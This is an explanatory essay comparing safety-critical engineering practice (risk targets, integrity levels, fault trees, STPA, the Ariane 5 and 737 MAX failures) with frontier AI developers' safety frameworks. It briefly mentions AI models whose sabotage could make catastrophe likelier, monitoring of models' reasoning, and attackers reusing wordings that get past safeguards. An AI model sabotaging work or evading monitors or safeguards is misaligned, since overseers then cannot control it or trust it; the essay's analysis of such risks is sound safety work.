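# How safety-critical engineering guards against rare catastrophic failures, and how to tell whether an AI developer does the same

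## What a rare catastrophic design failure is, and why ordinary engineering misses it

Safety-critical engineering deals with systems whose failure can kill people or do other irreversible harm, such as flight controls, reactor protection, railway signalling and some medical devices. Engineers in these fields have to make serious failures very rare and also give reasons to believe they are that rare. Makers of ordinary products can mostly skip the second task, because their customers soon find out how reliable the product is. But when a failure must not happen even once in the life of a whole fleet, experience comes too late to show whether the design is reliable enough.

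An emergency shutdown system for a pressurised chemical reactor can serve as an example; all its numbers are illustrative. The reaction gives off heat, and the plant's everyday controls keep temperature and pressure in range. About once in ten years, something happens that those controls cannot handle. For example, a cooling pump stops and the pressure climbs towards the point at which the vessel would burst. The shutdown system then has to act. Its sensors read the pressure, and a small computer closes the feed valves and opens a vent. Engineers call such an occasion a demand. The system sits idle between demands, so a defect in it can go unnoticed for years.

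### The basic terms

A catastrophic failure does harm so large or irreversible that it is unacceptable to wait for the first one and learn from it. An example is a burst vessel that kills the night shift. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as catastrophic when its harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of the service when it works, or when the two cannot be compared.

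Failures have two kinds of origin. A random hardware failure is a physical breakdown, such as a vent valve corroding until it sticks. It occurs in different copies at different times, at a rate engineers can measure. A design fault is a mistake in requirements, design, code or (for machine-learning systems) training that is present in every copy and causes failure whenever the triggering conditions arise. If a programmer enters the pressure limit in the wrong unit, every plant that buys the system gets the same wrong limit. Avižienis and colleagues, who use the term "development faults", call a fault dormant until some input activates it. A dormant fault can remain in a working system for decades without any outward sign.

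A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as pressure near the vessel's limit while people work beside it. Assurance means justifying confidence that a system will not cause a stated harm more often than a stated rate. For example, an engineer might use the design and test records to show why the vent will open all but a stated small fraction of the times it is needed.

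Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification suits the real world. If the specification requires the computer to close the feed valves at 40 bar, engineers verify the system by confirming that the valves close at that pressure. They validate the specification by confirming that 40 bar leaves enough time to save the vessel.

### Two healthy units, one mistake

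Protection against random hardware failures can be useless against a design fault. The European launcher Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units, which measure its attitude and movement, so that one could take over if the other broke down. The units had identical hardware and software. On the launcher's first flight, on 4 June 1996, both units stopped at almost the same time, about 37 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, and the launcher veered off its path, broke up and exploded.

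*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the inquiry board that Lions chaired, traced the loss of the rocket to one unprotected conversion of a floating-point number to an integer. Engineers had found seven variables whose conversion could cause an error. They protected four and left three unprotected, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload under 80% and believed that the remaining values were physically limited or had a large margin. They were wrong about one of the three. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, and the board found no evidence that anyone had checked the reasoning against trajectory data. The function that contained the conversion served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the programme had kept it for commonality with Ariane 4.

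The error led to the loss of the launcher because the specification required each unit to shut down its processor on any such error. That rule is reasonable when an error means broken hardware, since a working backup unit can then take over. On this flight the backup ran the same software on the same trajectory, so the rule shut down both units although neither had anything physically wrong with it. Lions attributed the rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of "only addressing random hardware failures". The board recommended that engineers instead assume software is faulty until the best accepted methods can demonstrate that it is correct.

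The launcher carried no people, and the engineers could correct the software before the next launch, so the loss was very expensive but not a catastrophic failure by the strict definition.

### Build, release, observe, repair

Most engineering relies on lessons of this sort, though from less serious failures. A team builds a product, releases it, sees what goes wrong, fixes it and repeats the process. This practice is normal and accepted even where quality is high. Avižienis and colleagues note that microprocessor makers typically keep finding design faults throughout a chip's life and publish periodic lists of them, and that software teams usually restore service first and then correct faults with patches or workarounds. Working this way is an efficient way to learn which of the many possible mistakes matter.

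The loop works only if failures are frequent enough for somebody to see them, survivable, and repairable afterwards. When a phone app crashes for one user in a thousand, the crash reports come in within hours, nobody gets hurt, and an update goes out the same week. The loop can even improve safety when accidents are small and common. A building firm can count the injuries that keep its workers at home and see from year to year whether its precautions help.

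Suppose the shutdown system has a design fault that defeats it on one demand in a hundred. With one demand every ten years, a single plant would wait a thousand years on average for the fault to cause a failure. Over thirty years of operation, the plant would meet about three demands and have about a 97% chance of getting through them all without a failure. In that case, its record would look the same as that of a plant without the fault. Fifty plants with the same system would together see a failure about once in twenty years, which is often enough for somebody to notice but far too seldom to guide a repair programme.

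Engineers discover the fault only when the vessel bursts. They get no milder warning, because the shutdown system acts only when everything before it has already failed. Afterwards they can correct the design, but they cannot undo the deaths, and the other forty-nine plants run with the same mistake until the correction reaches them. Harm can also be irreversible without an explosion. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the loss of secret information as an example.

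Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have worked on the assurance of critical software since the 1980s. They accept some learning by doing for new technologies whose failures society can tolerate. But in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they say this approach is not directly applicable where the risk is existential, irreversible or otherwise of high consequence to society.

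Critical industries use the loop too. Commercial aviation requires prompt reporting and investigation of every incident, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) orders corrections to faults found in service. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which, under plausible assumptions, such repairs improve long-run safety considerably, even when some are imperfect. But the loop works in aviation because engineers did a great deal beforehand to create the conditions for it. Aviation also requires that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure, so a fault that appears in service should cause an incident rather than a crash, and investigators can learn from it before anyone is killed.

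### The eight steps

Their work beforehand follows a fairly settled order. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a simplified version in eight steps, with aircraft flight control as their main example. The same steps can apply to the shutdown system.

1. The engineers describe the environment. For an autopilot that means the aeroplane, its aerodynamics, the weather, the people and other systems it interacts with, and the sensors with the ways in which they fail and how often. For the shutdown system it means the vessel, the chemistry, the cooling circuit and the plant's operators.

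2. They write the system requirements, which state what effect the system must have on that environment and leave open how it will do so. An autopilot in altitude-hold mode must keep the aircraft within some range of height. The shutdown system must bring the pressure down before the vessel bursts.

3. They carry out a hazard analysis, a search for circumstances in which the environment and the requirements together could lead to harm. An aircraft whose nose pitches down without a command is a hazard of flight control. For the reactor, one hazard is a runaway reaction while the vent line is blocked. The nuclear industry also fixes a "design basis", the worst challenges from outside that the system has to withstand.

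4. They write safety requirements, which constrain what the system may do and say how rarely it may fail. For a civil airliner these include a failure rate so low that nobody expects a single catastrophic failure in the lifetime of all aircraft of the type. They also demand defence in depth, meaning several successive protections arranged so that no single failure leads to catastrophe.

5. They validate the requirements, which means establishing that the safety requirements eliminate or mitigate every hazard on the list. The work tends to lengthen the list. A fire suppression system in an electronics bay deals with fire but can itself fail, and a vent that saves the vessel may release toxic gas over the car park. The engineers repeat the analysis until it stops producing new hazards.

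6. They write the system specification, which describes how the system will work: which sensors the computer reads, how often, and which valves it moves. Anyone who comes across a dangerous circumstance at this stage, or later while writing code, reports it to the systems engineers, who may reopen the earlier steps.

7. They build the system and verify that the specification and the implementation satisfy the safety requirements. Part of the checking can take place while the system runs, by means of a guard, a simple and strongly checked component that watches a complex one and forces a safe state when a limit is crossed. The more critical the system, the more independent of the developers the verifiers have to be.

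8. They assemble a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Those who decide whether to put the aircraft or the plant into service can then challenge the argument before they rely on it.

Bloomfield and Rushby state that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, the check that code meets its requirements. They say investigators have attributed all the failures to requirements validation instead, often together with gaps in the description of the environment or in the hazard analysis. They do not list the accidents behind this sweeping claim. Their example is the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes involving MCAS, a flight-control function that could push the nose down. The developers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor.

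Ariane 5 partly fits this pattern. The supplier of the inertial units followed its specification and rigorously tested the equipment against heat, vibration and similar conditions. But no test used the Ariane 5 trajectory, because the partners had agreed to leave it out of the specification. According to Lions, a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. A team that checks its product only against the specification, however carefully, will not find this kind of mistake.

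### Different methods, not more effort

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that critical systems need different methods of development and justification, and that it is "not sufficient to just try harder" or to pick the best of the everyday development methods. The failure rates in question lie outside any individual's experience, so an engineer's sense of what usually works, formed on systems that fail every few weeks, is a poor guide to them.

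A team working on the shutdown system could double its testing, hire better programmers and fix every reported fault, and still have no evidence about how the system would handle the demand that nobody thought of. To assess that demand, the team has to reason from an understanding of how the system works and what could happen around it. In the classical approach that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, engineers examine the design and construction until they have justified confidence that few or no faults remain, and from that confidence they predict a low probability of failure. Testing and operating experience then support the prediction.

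None of this requires unusual tools. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, aviation verifies its software mainly with code reviews, static analysis (automatically examining code without running it) and testing, which are slow and expensive, and uses very little mathematical proof. Ordinary teams use the same techniques, but they generally lack the chain that runs from a list of hazards through validated requirements to an argument that somebody else can challenge. The claim that this chain is necessary rests on long experience and the arithmetic of rare events, since nobody has run matched projects with and without it.

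### Why people compare frontier AI with such systems

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, invites the comparison because some of its possible failures would allow no second attempt. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by a former engineering physicist who now works on AI safety, describes a sensor for a solar probe that engineers could test on Earth for heat and radiation, but that had to work the first time it entered the Sun's corona. The author expects that the first AI systems able to entrench their own power irreversibly will also have to work the first time. The comparison is disputed, partly because it is unclear whether anyone could write a specification for such a system. Bloomfield and Rushby add that specification and verification are difficult because engineers do not understand in detail how a learned model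 works, and that the earlier steps are difficult too because the developer of a general-purpose model does not know the environments in which others will use it. One commenter on the essay replied that high reliability on narrow tasks would still be worth having, just as safe cars are worth having even though they do not solve every traffic problem. The essay also addresses the objection that AI improves gradually, so developers can keep learning from low-stakes trials. The author answers that no safe trial reproduces the conditions of full deployment. Much of the disagreement is about whether the failures of very capable AI will first appear in small, visible and repairable forms.

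## Setting how rare a failure must be

Before engineers can design the shutdown system, they need to know how often it may fail. They start from a rate of harm that people will tolerate and work backwards to a maximum failure rate for each part of the system. Without these limits, they would not know when to stop improving it, because one more sensor or one more year of checking would always make failure a little rarer.

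### How much risk people tolerate

The starting figure comes from a judgement about what people will tolerate, not from a calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby treat tolerability as a social and political question about who bears the risk and who benefits. People accept deaths on the roads that they would not accept on aircraft or trains. Bloomfield and Rushby also mention a judgement that being killed by an autonomous vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than dying in an accident caused by a human driver.

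*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives risk figures for oil refining and crewed spaceflight. In a well-run American refinery, the highest yearly risk that managers routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death, which is close to the average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. NASA's limit for a crewed mission is much higher, at a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew, and the essay puts the actual failure rate of crewed launches nearer to 1%. One reason to hold a chemical plant to a stricter limit is that the people who live beside it haven't chosen the risk, whereas astronauts know the odds and choose to fly.

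Nuclear safety goals set separate limits for damage to the reactor core and for the release of radioactivity. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, whose experts advised the International Atomic Energy Agency, proposed that severe core damage should happen less than about once in 10,000 years of operation at existing plants and once in 100,000 years at new ones. A large release of radioactivity should be at least ten times rarer. The group could tolerate core damage more often than a release because a damaged core may harm nobody outside the plant if the containment building holds. With about 400 reactors running worldwide, a rate of once in 10,000 years per reactor would still mean a damaged core somewhere about every 25 years.

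British law also requires employers to make risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), even if it already meets a fixed target. Under a test from a 1949 court case about a death in a coal mine, an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, set out two risk levels in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regards a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable in all but exceptional cases, and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, employers must keep making improvements until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate.

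Suppose an explosion at the reactor would kill five people, and a second vent would cut the chance of one from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 per year. Over thirty years, the vent would prevent 0.0135 deaths on average (5 × 0.00009 × 30). If the company values preventing one death at £2 million, the benefit is worth £27,000. A cost of £60,000 would be out of proportion to that benefit, but hardly grossly so, and the company would probably have to install the vent. It could refuse if the vent cost £5 million.

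### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

In civil aviation, each catastrophic failure condition may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, regardless of which faults cause it. European guidance on certification rule 25.1309, which covers the systems of large aeroplanes, explains where the figure came from.

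Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. About a tenth of these came from failures of the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours, and regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. But nobody could compare a design with that total until every system had been through a numerical analysis. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each of them an equal share:

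1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The guidance describes the number 100 as an arbitrary assumption, and the safety of the whole aircraft depends on it. If an aircraft had 500 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, its systems would cause a catastrophe once every two million hours, five times as often as the regulators intended.

This limit expresses as a number the requirement that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. If those aircraft together fly 60 million hours before they retire, a single failure condition at its limit has about a 6% chance of ever occurring, which meets the requirement. But a hundred conditions at their limits would together cause about six accidents. The requirement therefore holds for each condition separately, but a fleet could meet every limit and still lose aircraft.

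### A target for the shutdown system

The company that owns the chemical plant can reason the same way. Suppose it will tolerate a fatal accident there no more than once in 10,000 years, and its engineers count ten hazards that could cause one. If they divide that rate equally among the hazards, the tolerable rate for the explosion is once in 100,000 years.

The vessel bursts when a demand arises and the shutdown system fails to meet it. The explosion rate is therefore the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protective function fails when it is called on. A demand comes about once in ten years, so:

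probability of failure on demand ≤ (1/100,000 per year) ÷ (1/10 per year) = 1/10,000

The faulty system that failed once in a hundred demands would miss this target by a factor of a hundred. If fifty plants met the target for thirty years, the chance of at least one explosion among them would be about 1.5%.

The calculation depends as much on the demand rate as on the shutdown system. If the cooling pump turns out to stop every year, the shutdown system has to be ten times more reliable, failing no more than 1 in 100,000 times it is needed. Engineers therefore have to keep counting demands once the plant is running. If there are too many, a more reliable pump may be the cheapest way to meet the target again.

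### Integrity levels

The next step is to turn the figure into instructions for the people who will build the system. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, does this with four safety integrity levels. A function's level sets how rigorously engineers must develop it. Engineers assign the level based on how much the function has to reduce the risk, which depends on how severe a failure would be and how often the function is needed.

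| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

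The shutdown system's target, at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands, is the boundary between levels 3 and 4. Chemical companies rarely build to level 4 and usually change the plant instead. For example, they might add a mechanical relief valve that fails on 1 demand in 100. The computer can then fail that often too and the two together will still meet the target, provided no single cause can disable both.

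Engineers know how often valves and sensors break, so they can calculate whether a design's rate of random hardware failures falls within its band. They have no such data on design faults, so the level also determines how they must work. For example, IEC 61508 recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to specify software requirements exactly, at levels 2 and 3, and highly recommends them at level 4. An independent person can assess a level 1 function, but a level 4 function needs an independent organisation.

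Under the aviation standard DO-178C, software is assigned a level based on the worst effect that a fault in it could contribute to. Each level has a list of objectives that the developers must meet. For some objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit on such an effect, per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent checker |
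|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | None | 0 | 0 |

The list of objectives more than doubles from level D to level C, where developers start to need evidence about the inside of the program as well as its outward behaviour. At level C, their tests must run every statement in the code, and at level B, also every outcome of every decision. Level A adds only two objectives to level B, but it requires an independent checker for twelve more objectives than level B does.

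The limits in the table apply to effects on the aircraft, and DO-178C gives no failure rate for the software itself. Regulators instead accept the work it prescribes as sufficient for software that could contribute to such an effect. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, call this an indirect probabilistic assessment, because a developer justifies a claim about probability by following a standard. They point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer has to decide how much assurance is enough.

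### Capability thresholds in AI frameworks

AI developers grade danger by what a model can do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background make weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The third covers models with enough access and autonomy that their sabotage could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model crosses the fourth if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

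At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that the harm in question will not happen or will not become significantly more likely. It says it cannot yet specify which evaluations or mitigations will be needed, and acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. It presents these standards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot commit to follow alone. Earlier versions were firmer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy tied each capability level to the mitigations required to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, though that policy did not define "acceptable" with a number either.

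OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability thresholds. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one. A group of OpenAI's own safety leaders judges the risk that remains after the safeguards and advises the company's leadership, which decides. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that OpenAI's Astra was the first model designated Critical, for its cybersecurity capability. In November 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review at each stage from research to public release, and the test is still whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access.

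The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company reviews a safety case before publicly launching a model that has reached one of these levels.

None of these frameworks sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Their thresholds work roughly like the severity column in DO-178C, since they identify models that need more care. But an aircraft manufacturer knows the 71 objectives for level A before it writes any code, while an AI developer decides what is sufficient when it reaches the threshold and then evaluates that decision itself.

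The standard can also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's policy lets it base decisions partly on how little risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models, though the company promises to acknowledge when it considers the absolute risk significant. In aviation, the one-in-a-billion limit stays the same even if another manufacturer builds a less safe aircraft.

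Individual assessments might still contain numbers. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, in which it has to analyse the "remaining absolute risk" from each threat. On the web page that records changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes these reports as quantifying risk. MIRI's essay predates them, and its author knew of no major laboratory that had published a concrete estimate of residual risk. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. Under the British rule, the company would have to weigh that overhead against an estimate of how much risk the monitoring removes.

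### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on common limits. According to Anews, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote the piece. It says developers should limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raise the limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They should also demonstrate that sufficient safeguards are in place before they pass each capability threshold. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

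Like aviation, the proposal places the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. OpenAI's framework already requires safeguards during the development of Critical models. A shared rule would also bind competitors, so a company would not fall behind for being cautious.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations to locate the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its logarithm is the average of −log *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means better prediction. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's log-perplexity score has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8.

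Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure eight days earlier and listed its weaknesses himself, as Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports. Laboratories measure it on different data. It does not reflect chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem step by step before answering, although this greatly increases what models can do. Nobody knows the lowest possible value, and as models approach it, ever smaller improvements will correspond to larger jumps in ability. These are serious defects in a safety limit, because a model could become much more dangerous while its score stayed the same, and the scale would be least informative for the most capable models.

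Even a perfect measure of capability would show only when a developer has to prove something, not how strong the proof must be. OpenAI does not give a figure for the first limit or a tolerable probability of failure. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that the proposal leaves open who would verify compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

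### Should AI developers state a number?

MIRI's essay argues that developers should explain what residual risk they accept on everybody's behalf and why they are sure of it. In mature industries, decision-makers see an estimate of the risk if nobody acts, a list of proposed measures, and an estimate of the risk that would remain after those measures. Rough figures are enough, since assessors commonly round to the nearest factor of ten. For comparison, the essay cites a 2023 survey in which AI experts gave a median estimate of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, for human extinction from AI. The essay notes that this figure covers the whole field, not one project in one year, but argues that even an estimate several factors of ten lower would stop work in any mature industry.

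The essay contrasts these figures with a story about the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project. Some of the scientists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton is supposed to have decided that he would leave the project if the chance was above three in a million. The evidence for this number is weak, since it comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, seventeen years after the events, based on an interview with him. In Buck's version, the calculated chance was slightly below the limit and the project went on. Compton's 1956 memoir describes the fear and his refusal to run such a risk, but gives no number. Hans Bethe, who did the early calculations, later denied that there had ever been a real chance of it.

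The surviving technical report, by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller (1946), contains no such probability. The physicists compared the energy a burning atmosphere would produce with the energy it would lose, and found that the losses were always greater. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The story is therefore poor evidence that anyone on the project worked to a numerical limit. It is a better example of scientists ruling out a catastrophe because they understood the physics, and nobody yet understands AI models that well.

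That lack of understanding is the main objection to numerical limits. To repeat the shutdown calculation for a safeguard against biological weapons, a developer would need to know how many capable people will seek a model's help each year, how often the safeguard will fail to stop them, and how often that help would lead to mass death. The developer can test the safeguard, but it has little data on the other two. Attackers also differ from a cooling pump that stops at random, because someone who finds a wording that gets past the safeguard can use it again and share it.

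It is also difficult to be confident enough in a safety argument. Bloomfield and Rushby separate how safe a system is judged to be from how sure the assessors are of that judgement. Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify the assessors' confidence for a small fragment of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They doubt that anybody could be that confident in judgements about uncertain future events, and expect a complete argument to be harder still. They note that several independent arguments for the same claim might provide more confidence.

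Even 95% confidence in a safety argument is modest when the claimed risk is very small. Suppose a developer argues that the yearly chance of catastrophe is one in a million, and there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000 when the argument is wrong, that possibility alone contributes 1 in 20,000 (0.05 × 0.001) to the yearly risk, which is fifty times the developer's figure.

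These problems make a published estimate of residual risk hard to believe, particularly from a company that wants to launch its product. The MIRI author remarks that industrial companies, too, often use motivated reasoning to keep a risk out of the category that would shut down a plant. But a government or a developer can set a target, the highest yearly risk it will tolerate, without knowing the present risk. Whether tests could ever show that a model meets the target is a separate problem. Without a target, nobody can tell how far short the evidence falls, and "sufficient" can come to mean whatever protection is ready by the launch date. Barrett and colleagues doubt the numbers but still recommend trying to assign them, because the attempt improves the argument. Aviation's limit assumes 100 failure conditions, a count its own guidance calls arbitrary, but the limit is still useful because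 every manufacturer has to meet it and show the regulator its analysis.

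## Finding how the system could fail

A target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands sets how reliable the shutdown system has to be. To find out whether a design meets it, engineers need to know how that design could fail, so they search for possible failures using hazard analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that even the best methods depend on the skill and experience of the people who use them. Three of the main methods start from different places. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from a single part, a fault tree starts from the catastrophe, and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the commands that people and machines give one another.

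### From a part to its consequences

For a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers need a list of the system's parts and drawings of how they connect. They record in a table every way each part can fail, how that failure would affect the rest of the system, and whether anyone would notice. They then search the table for failures that are severe, hidden or both.

Suppose the shutdown system now has two channels. Each has its own computer and vent valve, and either vent alone can save the vessel, but both computers read the same pressure sensor. A few rows of the table might look like this:

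| Part | How it fails | Effect | Would anyone notice before a demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vent valve A | Sticks shut | Channel B has to act alone | Only if someone tests the valve |
| Vent valve A | Opens by itself | Gas escapes and production stops | Yes |
| Computer B | Halts | Channel A has to act alone | Yes, if it has an alarm |
| Pressure sensor | Reads too high | Both vents open needlessly | Yes |
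| Pressure sensor | Sticks at a normal reading | Neither vent opens | Probably not |

The last row shows a serious weakness. The method is good at finding weaknesses like this because engineers know from experience how sensors and valves break. But they consider one failure at a time, so they can miss two individually harmless faults that are deadly together. They also start from a broken part, so the table has no natural place for a computer that works properly but has the wrong pressure limit.

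### From a catastrophe to its causes

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. Engineers choose one event they want to prevent and ask what could directly cause it. Where any one of several causes would be enough, they join them with an OR gate. Where all of them have to occur together, they use an AND gate. They repeat the question for each cause until they reach events whose probability they can take from records. For the shutdown system, with illustrative numbers, the tree is small:

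- Neither vent opens on demand (OR)
  - The shared sensor reads too low: 2 in 1,000
  - Both channels fail (AND)
    - Channel A fails (OR): its computer halts, 1 in 1,000; its vent sticks, 4 in 1,000
    - Channel B fails (OR): its computer halts, 1 in 1,000; its vent sticks, 4 in 1,000

The engineers then calculate upwards. Small probabilities approximately add at an OR gate, and they multiply at an AND gate if the events are independent:

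one channel fails: 0.001 + 0.004 = 0.005

both channels fail: 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

neither vent opens: 0.002 + 0.000025 = 0.002025

On their own, the two channels would fail together once in 40,000 demands, which easily meets the target. With the shared sensor, the system fails about once in 500 demands, twenty times as often as the target allows. Better valves would hardly help, because the sensor would still fail once in 500 demands even if both channels were perfect. If each channel had its own sensor, the system would fail about once in 20,000 demands, provided the sensors failed independently.

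Besides the probability, the tree gives the engineers a list of the smallest combinations of events that lead to disaster. Here the sensor failing is enough by itself, so they know to spend their money on the sensor.

The tree contains only the causes that somebody thought of. A pressure limit entered in the wrong unit would make both computers fail, so it belongs beside the sensor at the top of the tree, but nobody has a failure rate for it. An analyst who therefore leaves it out gets a precise estimate of the risk that is too low.

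### When every part works

Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "system failures" for accidents in which parts that each meet their requirements interact in a way nobody expected. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, developed a four-step method called STPA to find such interactions.

1. The engineers list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then turn each hazard into a constraint. At the plant, the loss is the death of the night shift and the hazard is a vessel near its pressure limit. The constraint is that the pressure must stay below that limit.

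2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Managers set procedures for the operators, the operators can reset the computers, the computers move the valves, and the sensors report the pressure.

3. They ask how each command could be unsafe. It might be missing when needed, do harm when given, come at the wrong moment, or last for the wrong length of time. For example, an operator might reset the system, which closes the vents, while the reaction is still producing heat.

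4. They work out why somebody would do that. Perhaps the control-room display averages the pressure over the past few minutes to keep the figure steady. The vents open, the pressure drops, and the operator resets the system as the procedure allows. The pressure climbs again, but the display lags behind. The computers keep the vents shut for three minutes after a reset, so that the valves do not open and close repeatedly, and the vessel bursts.

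In this scenario, every part meets its specification. The engineers list the unsafe commands and the scenarios that could lead to them, then turn that list into new requirements, such as keeping the vents open until the temperature has fallen too.

STPA gives no probabilities, so the engineers cannot use it to show that a design meets the 1 in 10,000 target. The list it produces can be long, and the method doesn't rank its items. The list also depends on who draws the control structure. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that different analysts working from the same material would plausibly identify different hazards.

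### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how a hazard can get through a mature process of this kind. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing's tests showed that these tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was already high. So Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down.

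*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how MCAS worked. It activated and moved the nose down when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the nose down again five seconds later. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed three safety issues with this design: its reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands, and the authority MCAS had over the stabiliser.

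Boeing classified the hazard of MCAS acting when it should not as "major", meaning that it might reduce control or give the crew more work. A failure with a major effect is allowed up to once in 100,000 flight hours, ten thousand times as often as a catastrophic one. The rule that no single fault may cause a failure also applies only to catastrophic failures, so the classification allowed a design that relied on one sensor.

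Boeing based the classification on how it expected pilots to react. In a simulator, it moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched pilots respond. It concluded that they would recognise the movement, correct it with the controls, and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser if it continued. These assumptions agreed with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. But Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off the stick shaker (a stall warning that vibrates the control column) and alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, so the pilots in the simulator had a much easier problem to diagnose. After deciding in March 2016 to revise MCAS for low-speed flight, Boeing repeated the simulator evaluation and left the classification unchanged.

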